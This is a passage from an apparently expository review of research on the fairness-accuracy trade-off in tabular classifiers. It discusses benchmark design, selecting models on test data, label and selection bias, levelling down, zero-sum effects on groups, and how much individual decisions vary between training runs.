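HSIC's results also depended on the dataset. It was not the clear winner on Compas or German Credit, two small datasets on which it was trained with small batches. Ganesh and colleagues suggest this is because HSIC estimates dependence by comparing pairs of people within a batch. A batch of 1,024 people contains more than 500,000 pairs, but a batch of 32 contains only 496. This weakness was not visible in the benchmark's average over all datasets because most of the datasets are large.

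Ganesh and colleagues then pooled the results from all settings and seeds and kept each method's Pareto frontier. Several methods had competitive trade-offs on almost every dataset. HSIC, the prejudice remover and the acceptance-rate penalty all did well on Adult, and all seven methods were competitive on German Credit. They argue that much of one method's apparent advantage over another comes from the choice of setting.

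This is a convincing criticism of single-setting benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the methods are equally good. Ganesh and colleagues judged the frontiers from plots, without a statistical test, and German Credit's test set is so small that even quite different methods would be hard to tell apart. Tuning also doesn't remove every difference. Cruz and Hardt also tuned every method, yet learned fair representations still lost far more accuracy than the exponentiated gradient reduction. Tuning may matter most among similar methods, such as penalties added to the same neural network.

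When the trade-offs are too close to tell apart, a user can choose a method on other grounds, such as training time. On a large census dataset, training with the acceptance-rate penalty took 6 minutes 50 seconds, almost the same as training an ordinary model, while training with HSIC took just over 10 minutes. Methods also differ in how many individual decisions change between equally accurate models.

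### Choosing the frontier on test data

Trying many settings creates a new problem if researchers use the test set to choose among the results. Suppose a method produces many models that all have a true accuracy of 85% and the same fairness violation. On a test set of 5,000 people, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about half a point. The model that looks best is the one whose accuracy is most overestimated by chance, and this overestimate tends to grow with the number of models. If the errors are independent, the expected measured accuracy of the apparent winner is about 85.8% with 10 models and 86.3% with 100.

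| Models tried | Expected accuracy of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.8% |
| 50 | 86.1% |
| 1,000 | 86.6% |

The effect is smaller in practice, because models tested on the same people share some of their errors. It occurs on both axes of a Pareto frontier, because the frontier keeps models that scored well by chance on accuracy, fairness or both. Methods benefit more if they have more candidate models or if their results vary more between seeds. An unstable method can therefore have an impressive frontier that users can't count on reproducing.

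Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing models on validation data and reporting their results on test data that played no part in the choice. In the example, the winner's expected test accuracy then returns to 85%. Some of the chosen models may dominate others on the test set, but researchers should still plot them all, because dropping the dominated ones would be another selection on test data.

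Cruz and Hardt followed this rule for their own post-processed model, using 20% of each dataset for validation and 20% for testing. But anyone who looks for a rival above that model's curve is picking the best of 1,000 models by their test results, which are partly luck. This favours the rivals, so it can't explain why post-processing did well.

Cruz and Hardt calculated their confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the test set and recalculating the results. With about 320,000 people in the test set for the income task, the margin on accuracy is only around 0.14 points. These intervals cover the variation that comes from which people are in the test set, but not the variation that would come from training the models again.

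Ganesh and colleagues do not describe a separate validation step for choosing their frontiers, so the tuned results may look somewhat better than they should. They tuned every method over the same settings, which limits the advantage any one method could gain, but the less stable methods probably benefited more.

### Which datasets a ranking comes from

More careful statistics can't fix a poor dataset. Cruz and Hardt avoided Compas and German Credit, although both are popular in fairness research. They cite work that found measurement biases and label leakage in Compas. Label leakage means that the features contain information about the outcome that a model would not have when making a real prediction. German Credit has only 1,000 records, from 1973 to 1975, and coding problems make it impossible to recover each person's sex accurately. A study that reports a smaller gap between men and women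 on German Credit may therefore not be comparing men with women.

When methods are compared on only a few datasets, one can look better by chance. If two methods were equally likely to win on any dataset, one or the other would win on at least four out of five datasets 38% of the time. Thousands of training runs on the same five datasets would not change that figure. With 44 independent datasets, an equally lopsided result would almost never happen by chance.

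In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) assembled a collection of that size, called FairGround. Its 44 tabular datasets range from 118 to more than 3.2 million records, and nearly 60% come from the United States. Pairing the datasets with different sensitive attributes gives 136 scenarios. Simson and colleagues tested seven mitigation methods and an ordinary logistic regression on every scenario, with five seeds and splits each, or 5,440 models in total.

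No method was consistently best, and the rankings changed considerably between datasets and seeds. Learned fair representations, grid search and adversarial training tended to rank well. But learned fair representations sometimes failed completely because training did not converge or everyone got the same label. Adversarial training often reduced the fairness gap but made predictive performance much worse.

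Simson and colleagues compared each mitigated model with the logistic regression from the same scenario and seed, which avoids much of the problem with the do-nothing method. In many cases, mitigation changed performance or fairness by no more than 0.01. Differences that small are within the sampling error of most of the test sets discussed here, so methods can rank differently even when there is no real difference between them.

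They also trained random forests on 27 characteristics of the datasets to predict where each method would work. How well the other features reveal a person's group helped predict the change in the equalized odds gap for all seven methods. Differences between the groups' shares of favourable labels mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others. For adversarial training, the proportions of yes-or-no and whole-number columns were more important. These correlations across datasets don't establish why a method succeeds, but they could help a user find test datasets that resemble their own.

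Running every method on all 136 scenarios takes a lot of computation, so Simson and colleagues also built smaller collections, including one of 5 scenarios and one of 22. They started with one scenario and repeatedly added the one whose results correlated least with those already chosen. These collections are good for finding conditions in which a method fails, because each scenario adds information that the others lack. They are less suitable for estimating how a method will do on a typical dataset, because the scenarios were selected to give different results.

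## Accuracy measured against biased labels

If the recorded labels are unfair to one group, a classifier loses measured accuracy on a performance-fairness plot whenever it disagrees with them, even when it is right. Testing the method on more datasets doesn't fix this if all their labels are biased in the same direction.

Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women. In each group 400 people are qualified, but past managers marked 200 of the qualified women as unqualified. One predictor correctly identifies who is qualified and accepts 400 men and 400 women. Another reproduces the managers' labels and accepts 400 men and 200 women.

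| Predictor | SPD | Accuracy on the records | Accuracy on the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | 0.20 | 100% | 90% |
| Identifies true qualification | 0 | 90% | 100% |

Closing the gap seems to lower accuracy by 10 points when accuracy is measured against the recorded labels, but it raises accuracy by 10 points when measured against the true labels. The SPD is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on labels.

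AOD does depend on the labels. The records list 800 women as unqualified, and the correct predictor accepts 200 of them. Measured against the records, its false positive rate is 25% for women and zero for men, and its true positive rate is 100% for both. Its AOD is therefore 0.125, compared with zero for the predictor that copies the records. On the true labels, the correct predictor's AOD is zero and the copying predictor's is 0.25, because the copying predictor rejects half of the qualified women. If the copying predictor were the original model, Fairea would class the correct one as lose-lose on accuracy and AOD, although it is better on both when measured against the true labels.

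The plot also does not distinguish the correct predictor from much worse ones. The employer could bring the copying predictor's SPD to zero in at least three ways.

| Change to the copying predictor | SPD | Accuracy on the records | Accuracy on the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the 200 women whom managers wrongly marked down | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| Accept 200 women at random from the 800 marked unqualified | 0 | 90% | 85% |
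| Reject 200 of the 400 accepted men at random | 0 | 90% | 80% |

All three appear at the same point on the plot, but their true accuracies are 100%, 85% and 80%, compared with 90% for the copying predictor.

### The argument that the cost is partly an artefact

The case against taking the plotted cost of fairness at face value has three premises.

1. Some recorded labels encode past unfairness towards a group.
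2. Researchers score classifiers against labels from the same records, so the test labels contain the same unfairness as the training labels.
3. A classifier that corrects the unfairness disagrees with the records where they are wrong, and the plot counts each of these disagreements as an error.

If all three hold, some of the accuracy that a mitigation method appears to lose is only agreement with wrong labels.

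There is good evidence for the first premise in some settings. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021) gives the example of redlining in the United States, where lenders marked qualified Black applicants as likely defaulters and refused them loans. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2023) describes a US health care algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were on average sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

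The second premise describes standard practice. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, point out that most comparative studies, including the original Fairea study and the comparison of 17 methods, trained and tested their models on biased data.

The third premise is the weakest, because a method may change the wrong decisions, as two of the three changes in the table do. Let $L$ be the accuracy that a method loses on the records compared with the original model. Let $k$ be the share of all people whose wrong label the original model reproduces and the method overrides, and let $j$ be the share for whom the reverse is true. Then

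$$\text{true change in accuracy} = -L + 2k - 2j.$$

Each overridden wrong label counts twice because it raises true accuracy but lowers accuracy measured against the records by the same amount. In the table, $L$ is 10 points, $j$ is zero and $k$ is 10%, 2.5% and 0%, which gives the changes of +10, −5 and −10 points. A method that loses two points on the records is actually more accurate than before if it corrects wrong labels for more than 1% of people and introduces none. With real data, researchers rarely know $k$ or $j$.

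Cooper and Abrams also object that treating fairness and accuracy as a trade-off rules out from the start the possibility that they improve together. Researchers often write about the "cost of fairness" but rarely about the "cost of accuracy", so they are expected to justify pursuing fairness but not accuracy. This is a reasonable criticism of how people describe the plots, but it doesn't establish how often the two goals agree. Measuring that requires data with both correct and biased labels.

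### Experiments and proofs with known bias

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, simulated data with both correct and biased labels. They generated some datasets from scratch and made others by treating the labels in Compas as correct and then adding bias. They trained classifiers on the biased labels and calculated F1-scores on both sets of labels. Classifiers with a fairness penalty or reweighing sometimes did worse than an ordinary classifier on the biased labels, but they did better on the correct ones, by a margin that grew as the labels became more biased.

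In these tests the two groups had equal shares of favourable labels before Wick and colleagues added bias. For Compas, they had to drop some records to make the shares equal. When they kept the original difference between the groups, fairness at first lowered the F1-score on the correct labels and raised it only when label bias was severe.

The employer example shows why there is a turning point. Suppose 400 men but only 300 women are truly qualified, and the records wrongly list $k$ of those women as unqualified. A classifier that copies the records makes $k$ errors. One that satisfies exact parity makes at least 100, for example by accepting all 300 qualified women and 100 unqualified ones. Even the best parity classifier is therefore less accurate than the one that copies the records if $k$ is below 100, the true difference between the groups, and more accurate only if $k$ is above 100.

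The simulations in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) show that fairness and accuracy can improve together, but not that they usually do. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer recommended accepting the paper for its ideas, despite finding the experiments weak. A reviewer objected that the experiments were synthetic and that one of the methods needed unlabelled data that was already fair.

Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a fairness constraint can recover the correct classifier from biased records. In the earlier example of equal groups with 400 qualified people each, suppose managers wrongly labeled 250 of the qualified women "unqualified" at random, so nothing in their applications distinguishes them from the other 150. Most women who look qualified now have the wrong label, so an ordinary learner rejects all women. Its accuracy is 92.5% on the records and 80% on the true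 labels.

If the learner must also equalize true positive rates, again measured on the records, it can either accept the qualified women, which adds 250 recorded false positives, or reject everyone, which gives 550 recorded errors. It accepts the women because that produces fewer recorded errors. Accuracy falls to 87.5% on the records but rises to 100% on the true labels.

The proof covers records in which qualified members of one group are missing, mislabelled or both, as long as the labels are not too noisy and the other group is large enough. Equalized odds does not work under such broad conditions. In this example, the correct classifier has a recorded false positive rate of 29% for women and zero for men, so requiring equal rates would rule it out. Statistical parity would work here, but only because equal numbers of men and women are qualified.

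### Correct labels with worse information

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) explain the trade-off differently in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* They assume that the labels are correct but that the features are less informative about the disadvantaged group, which makes its qualified and unqualified members harder to tell apart.

In their example, an exam score has a standard deviation of 1, and half of each group is qualified. Qualified people average 4 in both groups. Unqualified people average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the other. The error rates below follow from the normal distribution.

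| Group and cut-off | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people accepted | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged, best cut-off (2.0) | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Disadvantaged, best cut-off (2.5) | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Disadvantaged, equal-opportunity cut-off (2.0) | 2.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% |

Equal opportunity lowers accuracy for the disadvantaged group by 2.4 points here, even though every label is correct. Dutta and colleagues prove that "ideal" score distributions always exist for which the fair cut-off is also the most accurate. In the ideal distributions for this example, unqualified people in the disadvantaged group would have an average score of 0, like those in the privileged group.

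The theorem's ideal distributions are not unique, and its proof doesn't show that real applicants' scores follow one of them. An employer who uses the fair cut-off on today's exam will still accept 15.9% of the unqualified people in the disadvantaged group. Better information would reduce the error. When Dutta and colleagues add a second test, on which qualified people in that group average 2 and unqualified people average 1, equal opportunity is possible with an error of 7.3% instead of 9.1%.

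### The fair-world framework

Favier and colleagues turn the label-bias argument into a general framework. They assume that a chosen fairness criterion holds in a fair world, and that a biasing process distorts that world to produce the data researchers see. A good mitigation method learns from the distorted data but makes accurate predictions for the fair world. Fairness is then a form of accuracy, measured against the fair world's labels, which nobody can observe directly.

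The right correction depends on how the bias arose. Label bias changes people's labels, while selection bias changes who is in the data. Let $p$ be the true probability that a person with certain features in a certain group deserves the favourable label, and let $p_D$ be the corresponding probability in the data. If label bias takes the favourable label from a share $u$ of the group's deserving members and gives it to a share $v$ of the others, then

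$$p_D = (1-u)\,p + v\,(1-p).$$

Selection bias multiplies the odds instead:

$$\frac{p_D}{1-p_D} = \delta\,\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that a deserving person stays in the data divided by the chance that an undeserving one does. Both formulas assume that the bias depends only on a person's group and true label, which is a considerable simplification.

The two processes affect a model differently, as the employer's records show if half of the qualified women are either mislabelled or missing.

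| True chance that a woman is qualified | Chance in the data if half are mislabelled | Chance in the data if half are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% |

A model with a cut-off of 50% would reject the woman with an 80% chance if the bias came from mislabelling, but would still accept her if it came from missing records. The employer could undo the bias by lowering the cut-off for women to 25% for mislabelling or 33% for missing records. Favier and colleagues note that such corrections amount to setting a separate cut-off for each group, which is how Cruz and Hardt built their frontier. But Cruz and Hardt chose their cut-offs using recorded labels, whereas the cut-offs that would undo the bias depend on a bias that can't be seen in the records.

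Selection bias can also make parity the wrong target. If 200 qualified women are missing from the employer's data, 800 women remain, of whom 200 are qualified. A perfectly accurate predictor accepts 40% of the men and 25% of these women, so its SPD is 0.15. To close this gap without rejecting more men, the employer would have to accept 120 unqualified women. In the full population, this policy would accept 52% of women and 40% of men, a gap of 0.12 in women's favor.

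Favier and colleagues prove that a fair model generally still has a positive SPD on the biased data when selection works against only one group. This explains why, when Wick and colleagues' training data had selection bias, the fairness penalty and reweighing both overcorrected and became unfair to the other group.

Equalized odds compares people with the same label, so removing qualified women at random doesn't change the correct predictor's error rates, and the predictor's AOD stays at zero. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) describes conditions under which enforcing equalized odds on such data lets a learner recover the best classifier for the unbiased population. AOD is therefore reliable under this form of selection bias but not under label bias, while the reverse is true of SPD.

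Researchers usually can't tell from the data alone which bias they face. Favier and colleagues derive conditions that a dataset must meet if it came from label bias in a world with statistical parity. One of their toy datasets fails these conditions, so label bias in such a world can't explain it. Another meets them, but its true share of favourable labels could be anywhere between one third and two thirds. Selection bias is even harder to rule out, because any dataset could have come from a world with parity through some selection process. The fair world is therefore an assumption that needs support from evidence about how the data were collected.

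### Adding bias to fairer datasets

Legast and colleagues tested these ideas on real student records. They chose datasets in which men and women had similar pass rates, treated them as unbiased, and then added bias themselves. This let them train a model on biased data and score it on both the biased and unbiased versions of the same test set.

| Dataset | Students | Unprivileged group | Gap in pass rates |
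|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 649 | boys, 41% | 0.057 |
| StudentBalanced | 532 | boys, 50% | 0 |
| OULADstem | 7,040 | men, 82% | 0.025 |
| OULADsocial | 7,632 | men, 12% | 0.026 |

The Student data come from a Portuguese language course, and StudentBalanced leaves out some of the girls who passed. The OULAD datasets cover one science course and one social science course at the Open University, a British distance-learning university.

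To create label bias, Legast and colleagues lowered the unprivileged group's scores, added some noise and then applied the pass mark. They also created three forms of selection bias:

- Random selection removes members of the unprivileged group at random.
- Self-selection also removes only members of that group, but mostly those with low scores. This could happen if weaker candidates from one group are less likely to apply than equally weak candidates from another.
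- Malicious selection removes unprivileged students who passed and privileged students who failed, which makes the groups look further apart than they are.

They varied the strength of each bias and tested eight pre-processing and post-processing methods, counting three versions of reject-option classification separately. They averaged each result over ten splits of the data for label bias and five for selection bias. The main results use random forests, which were more accurate and stable than the decision trees and neural networks they also tried.

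With label bias on OULADstem, evaluating methods on the biased test labels led to almost the opposite recommendations from evaluating them on the unbiased ones. Reject-option classification tuned for SPD or EOD looked poor on the biased labels, but these two versions were the best methods on the unbiased labels. Massaging, equalized odds post-processing and leaving out the sex column looked good on the biased labels but lost a lot of accuracy on the unbiased ones.

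Selection bias also made the evaluation misleading. With malicious selection on the same dataset, reweighing and leaving out sex as a feature improved both accuracy and SPD on the unbiased test set. On the biased test set, they appeared to lower accuracy without reducing SPD.

The next table summarises how the methods performed on unbiased test data. It leaves out random selection, which had almost no effect beyond making the dataset smaller.

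| Method | Label bias | Self-selection | Malicious selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | mostly helped, except when bias was strong | helped | helped |
| Leaving out sex | helped, except when bias affected most of the data | helped | helped |
| Massaging | narrowed gaps, with mixed effects on accuracy | harmed | harmed, mainly on OULADstem |
| Reject-option, tuned for SPD | best method at moderate and high bias | harmed | harmed |
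| Reject-option, tuned for EOD | narrowed or maintained gaps | harmed | clearly helped only on OULADstem |
| Equalized odds post-processing | mixed | mixed | mixed |
| Calibrated equalized odds | no benefit or harm | no benefit or harm | harmed |

Self-selection removes weak candidates from the unprivileged group, which makes the group look stronger than it is. Massaging and reject-option classification failed in this setting because they can only give that group more favourable labels and the privileged group fewer, which widens the gap.

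Label bias also harmed unmitigated models more than selection bias did. With enough data and informative features, the models were accurate and fair under all but the most extreme selection bias. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that label bias increased unfairness much more than underrepresentation did, mainly by lowering the disadvantaged group's true positive rate.

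Legast and colleagues conclude that there is no trade-off between fairness and accuracy when the test data are fair. Their design makes this result likely. On the unbiased OULADstem labels, a perfect classifier has an SPD of only 0.025, so a classifier can be fully accurate and almost at parity. Leaving out sex works well for a similar reason, since sex is only a weak predictor of who passes in the unbiased data. The design did not guarantee the result, because several methods made both accuracy and fairness worse. The result also did not hold for every method, since equalized odds post-processing usually lost accuracy when it narrowed the gaps, even on the unbiased labels.

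The experiments are more convincing as evidence that biased test labels can reverse a ranking. They cover only student data with artificial biases. Legast and colleagues left out in-processing methods because these can favour weaker members of a minority over stronger ones, so the results can't show how the exponentiated gradient reduction or adversarial training would rank on fair labels.

### A dataset with two real labels

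In a dual-label dataset, each person has both a biased and a less biased label. Lenders and Calders built one in 2023 from the records of 856 school students. They showed people some of each student's features and asked them to guess whether the student would succeed. These guesses are the biased labels, so the bias comes from human judgement instead of a formula. The students' actual results are the less biased labels.

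In ABCFair, Defrance and colleagues trained models on this dataset's human guesses, applied fairness methods at several strengths and averaged the results over five random splits. As the models became fairer, their accuracy fell when measured against the guesses but rose when measured against the actual results. Methods with better trade-offs on the guesses did worse on the actual results.

This is the most direct evidence that the choice of labels can reverse a comparison on real data, but it comes from a single small dataset. A test set with 30% of the students would contain only 257 people, so an accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 5 points. The actual results may also be somewhat biased, as Defrance and colleagues acknowledge. Guesses by people who saw only part of a student's record are probably less reliable than most official labels, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

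A similar reversal occurs when researchers compare ways of collecting data. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) tested five active learning algorithms, which choose the examples that people should label next. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the cases the model is least sure about, had the smallest accuracy gap between men and women when measured against the observed labels, but the largest when measured against the quantity those labels were supposed to capture. The same pattern appeared in tests of offensive language detection.

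### Where fairness still costs accuracy

Label bias matters only if the labels are wrong about what the user wants to predict. A label can be correct and still reflect an unfair world. If a woman earns $40,000 because her employer underpays women, the Adult dataset correctly records her income as below $50,000. A model that predicts an income above $50,000 may describe what she would earn in a fairer world, but a lender who relied on it would misjudge what she can repay today.

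The argument is therefore much weaker against some of the evidence in earlier sections. The American Community Survey, the source of most of Cruz and Hardt's data, collects facts that people report about themselves, not judgments about them. Defrance and colleagues say that these data contain no label bias, although they may contain other biases. Wrong labels therefore can't easily explain the accuracy that methods lost on those tasks.

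When the labels are sound and the groups' shares of favourable labels differ, statistical parity limits accuracy, as in the bank example, where accuracy could not exceed 90%. Wick and colleagues accept this. They describe the earlier theories of the trade-off as valid under those theories' assumptions, and say that practitioners should reject their paper's conclusions wherever its assumption of equal groups doesn't fit.

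Part of the dispute is about what fairness methods are for. Favier and colleagues contrast their framework with an older one in which the law limits the gap between groups and a developer looks for the most accurate model within that limit. If a regulator requires parity whatever the true labels are, complying can reduce accuracy on sound labels, and a plot measures that loss correctly. If the aim is to undo errors in the records, a method that succeeds can score lower on the same plot because its accuracy is measured against the uncorrected labels.

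An employer that relies on managers' past ratings has good reason to doubt its labels. A bank that predicts repayment has more reliable labels, because it can observe who repaid. But it observes repayment only for people it lent to, so its data can have selection bias even when its labels are correct.

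## Effects on groups and individuals that the plot does not show

Two models can have the same accuracy and the same SPD even though one grants several times as many loans as the other. Suppose the bank accepts 25% of men and 7% of women. As in the earlier lotteries, it could close the gap by accepting 18 more women or by rejecting 18 of the men, but this time it chooses them by their scores.

| | Original | Expanding model | Restricting model |
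|---|---|---|---|
| Men accepted (high income) | 25 (20) | 25 (20) | 7 (7) |
| Women accepted (high income) | 7 (5) | 25 (10) | 7 (5) |
| SPD | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 84% | 84% |

The expanding model approves 50 loans and the restricting model approves 14, but their accuracies match. Exactly half of the 36 additional people the expanding model accepts have a high income, so accepting them corrects 18 errors and adds 18. On a plot of accuracy against SPD, the two models share one position, five percentage points above the replacement baseline. Their EODs differ only slightly, at 0.26 and 0.23.

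Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) found something similar on real data. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, they trained a neural network on the Adult dataset and applied several mitigation methods, choosing settings that gave similar accuracy and fairness.

| Model | Men accepted | Women accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.9% | 8.8% | 84.5% |
| Learned fair representations | 17.4% | 17.9% | 81.7% |
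| Adversarial training | 14.5% | 14.1% | 83.2% |
| Reject-option classification | 9.3% | 8.8% | 82.3% |

All three methods reduced the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates to less than one percentage point. Learned fair representations doubled the share of women accepted, while reject-option classification left the women's rate unchanged and cut the men's by two thirds. The standard version of reject-option classification also accepts borderline women, but this version seems to have changed only the decisions about men.

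### Levelling down

Levelling down means reducing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. The restricting model does this, as did reject-option classification on the Adult dataset. Replacing predictions with "reject" is an extreme case, because both groups lose.

A mitigation method can produce a model that rejects nearly everyone. In *Reranking individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) applied learned fair representations to Adult with default settings, and the resulting model accepted only 0.5% of people. Its SPD was 0.005 and its accuracy 76.6%, compared with 0.26 and 80.6% for the original model. About 76.1% of people in the dataset have a low income, so the replacement baseline at an SPD of 0.005 is about 76.2%. The model is slightly more accurate than this baseline, so it would count as a good trade-off.

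Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is a real harm that gap metrics cannot measure. Suppose a screening test finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. Missing more cancers in the first group would close the gap without helping anyone in the second. The EOD would be zero whether the test found 90%, 70% or 0% of cancers in both groups. Accuracy doesn't make up for this, because it weights a missed cancer the same as a false alarm.

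"The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning" calls the usual approach "strict egalitarianism by default", because researchers measure fairness only as equality between groups. Levelling down gives the worse-off group no benefit, so it also conflicts with other views of justice, such as prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off.

Their remedy is to set a minimum rate for every group. If the bank had to accept at least 60% of high earners in each group, the expanding model would pass because it accepts 65% of high-earning men and 91% of high-earning women. The restricting model would fail because it accepts 23% and 45%. The bank would also need a limit on bad loans, since it could meet the minimum by accepting everyone.

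One reply is that many benefits are scarce, so one group can gain only if another loses. If the bank has money for only 32 loans, the number its original model grants, parity means 16 for men and 16 for women, so nine men lose a loan to make room for nine women. Mittelstadt and colleagues' objection doesn't cover this case, because they object only to losses that are not causally linked to gains for the disadvantaged group.

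The limit of 32 loans doesn't justify the restricting model, though, because 18 of them would go unused. The bank could instead give 16 loans to each group with an accuracy of about 85.5% (interpolated between the cut-offs in these examples), which is higher than either model's. The limit does rule out the expanding model, which requires 50 loans. Under that model, 15 women with low incomes would also receive loans, and a loan may not benefit someone who can't repay it.

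### Whether mitigation is zero-sum

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured which groups gain or lose from bias mitigation on tabular data. They tested eight methods, including reweighing, adversarial training, MAAT and MirrorFair, on 44 tasks. The tasks combine five datasets with four kinds of model (logistic regression, random forests, support vector machines and neural networks), and 12 of them involve two sensitive attributes at once. For each group, they compared the acceptance rate, true positive rate and false positive rate with and without mitigation, over 20 runs.

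The 32 tasks with one sensitive attribute gave 256 pairs of method and task. The privileged group's acceptance rate fell significantly in 52% of these pairs and rose in 7%. The unprivileged group's rate rose in 64% and fell in 3%. The next table shows the average acceptance rates for five of the methods.

| Method | Privileged group | Unprivileged group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 34.8% |
| Reweighing | 44.6% | 38.5% |
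| Adversarial training | 46.2% | 35.4% |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 46.5% | 39.2% |
| Fair-SMOTE | 46.2% | 39.7% |
| MAAT | 46.4% | 37.9% |

Chen and colleagues call this pattern zero-sum because gains for one group came with losses for the other. Results were similar in the tasks with two attributes, where the most privileged of the four subgroups had a lower acceptance rate after mitigation in 49% of cases and the least privileged had a higher one in 68%.

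Earlier studies of images and text had instead found levelling down. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because large models fit their training data almost perfectly, as described earlier. In their own tests, the mitigated models got about 9% of the training data wrong on average, and the groups' rates moved in the same directions on training and test data.

"Zero-sum" is too strong if it means that gains and losses cancel out. With adversarial training, the privileged group lost almost three points and the other group gained less than one. MirrorFair raised the overall acceptance rate by 2.3 points, so the number of favourable decisions wasn't fixed. The published counts are also separate for each group, so the other group may have gained nothing in some of the pairs in which the privileged group lost. The results show that levelling down is not the usual outcome on tabular data,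 but it can happen there with reject-option classification, which the study did not include.

Chen and colleagues also tried to avoid the losses by applying MirrorFair only to the unprivileged group and keeping the original predictions for everyone else. Compared with ordinary MirrorFair on the 32 tasks, this raised the privileged group's acceptance rate in 19 and left the unprivileged group's rate statistically the same in 31. Accuracy was no different in 28. The overall acceptance rate was only one percentage point higher.

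This version nevertheless had a significantly worse SPD in 16 tasks and a better SPD in only one. On a performance-fairness plot, it would often appear to the right of ordinary MirrorFair at about the same height, and so look like the poorer method. It is poorer if the aim is parity, but may not be if the aim is better outcomes for the unprivileged group. This version also requires knowing each person's group at decision time, and an organisation with a fixed number of places may have no room for the extra acceptances.

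A more direct approach lowers the unprivileged group's cut-off until its acceptance rate matches the privileged group's, much as the bank's expanding model does. This approach had a better SPD than MirrorFair in 19 tasks but lower accuracy in 24.

Plotting the groups' prediction losses against each other can also reveal needless losses. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization: An Efficient Bilevel Framework*, did this for men and women with models that predict employment. As they increased the weight of a fairness penalty, the models moved away from the Pareto frontier, which means that another model could have reduced one group's loss without increasing the other's. They propose choosing the fairest model on the frontier, which they find by minimising a weighted sum of the groups' losses and adjusting the weights to improve the chosen fairness metric.

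This approach rules out some levelling down, but it counts only prediction errors as harm. The bank's original model misclassifies 16% of men and 8% of women. The expanding model misclassifies 16% of each group, and the restricting model misclassifies 24% of men and 8% of women. On errors alone, each alternative is worse than the original for one group and no better for the other, although the expanding model accepts twice as many high-earning women as the original.

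### Decisions that depend on the training run

Two models with the same acceptance rates may still accept different people. Researchers measure this with ambiguity, the share of people who get conflicting decisions from a set of equally good models. For $n$ people and a set of models $\mathcal{R}$, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{g,\,g'\in\mathcal{R}} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i)\neq g'(x_i)].$$

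The term for each person is 1 if any two models disagree about them and 0 otherwise. If the set consists of the bank's expanding and restricting models, and the expanding model accepts everyone the restricting one does, they disagree about 18 men and 18 women. Ambiguity is then 36 out of 200, or 18%.

Ganesh and colleagues found in their tuning experiments that several methods had similar trade-offs. They also measured ambiguity, which was 17% without mitigation on the Adult dataset, with race as the sensitive attribute.

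| Method on Adult | Ambiguity |
|---|---|
| No mitigation | 17% |
| HSIC | 28% |
| Penalty on the acceptance-rate gap | 30% |
| LAFTR | 32% |
| Prejudice remover | 34% |
| Penalty on the equalized odds gap | 37% |
| Penalty on the equal opportunity gap | 42% |
| Adversarial training | 47% |

Mitigation doesn't always increase ambiguity. The prejudice remover lowered it from 26% to 20% on one task from the American Community Survey, but raised it from 26% to 75% on another. On Compas, ambiguity was already 93% without mitigation. Ganesh and colleagues don't specify whether they pooled each method's three strengths when they calculated ambiguity. If they did, some of the disagreement would come from the change in strength rather than from chance.

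A fairness constraint can increase disagreement between models, even though it rules some of them out. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*. A model accepts everyone whose single feature exceeds a cut-off, and the most accurate cut-off is 0, with an AOD of 0.15. Limiting AOD to 0.10 rules out that cut-off. Two others, one on each side of 0, then tie for best, and whether people who fall between them are accepted depends on which one the developer picks.

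They also prove that good scores on the plot put no useful limit on ambiguity. If ten models are each wrong about a different tenth of each group, every model is 90% accurate and has an ERD of zero, but everyone gets a wrong decision from one model and a right decision from the other nine.

Real models are less extreme, but the effect can still be large. Long and colleagues trained ten random forests with different seeds to predict US high school students' performance, then applied a fairness method to each. The corrected models gave consistent predictions for about half of the students, but for 20% the prediction was comparable to a coin flip. On data from Brazil's college entrance exam, mitigation cut AOD from 0.28 to 0.04 and lowered accuracy only from 67% to 66%. The plot shows this large gain in fairness and small loss of accuracy, but not that mitigation also made many students' scores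 vary more between seeds. One post-processing method largely avoided this problem, and its models agreed on 90% of students.

Their remedy is to average the scores of many models. Averaging 30 models on the Brazilian data, or 17 on the US data, brought the variation back to the level of the unmitigated models, and the averaged models kept their small fairness gaps. The theory behind the remedy is much weaker than these results. For two separate averages of $m$ models each, the probability that a person's two scores differ by at least $\nu$ is at most

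$$4e^{-\nu^2 m/2}.$$

This formula requires 877 models to guarantee a difference under 0.1 with 95% probability. The support for averaging 20 or 30 models therefore comes from experiments, and averaging that many multiplies the computation needed for training.

Krco and colleagues measured which people received a different decision when a fairness method replaced the original model. They ran each method ten times and counted how many people were affected on average and how many were affected in every run.

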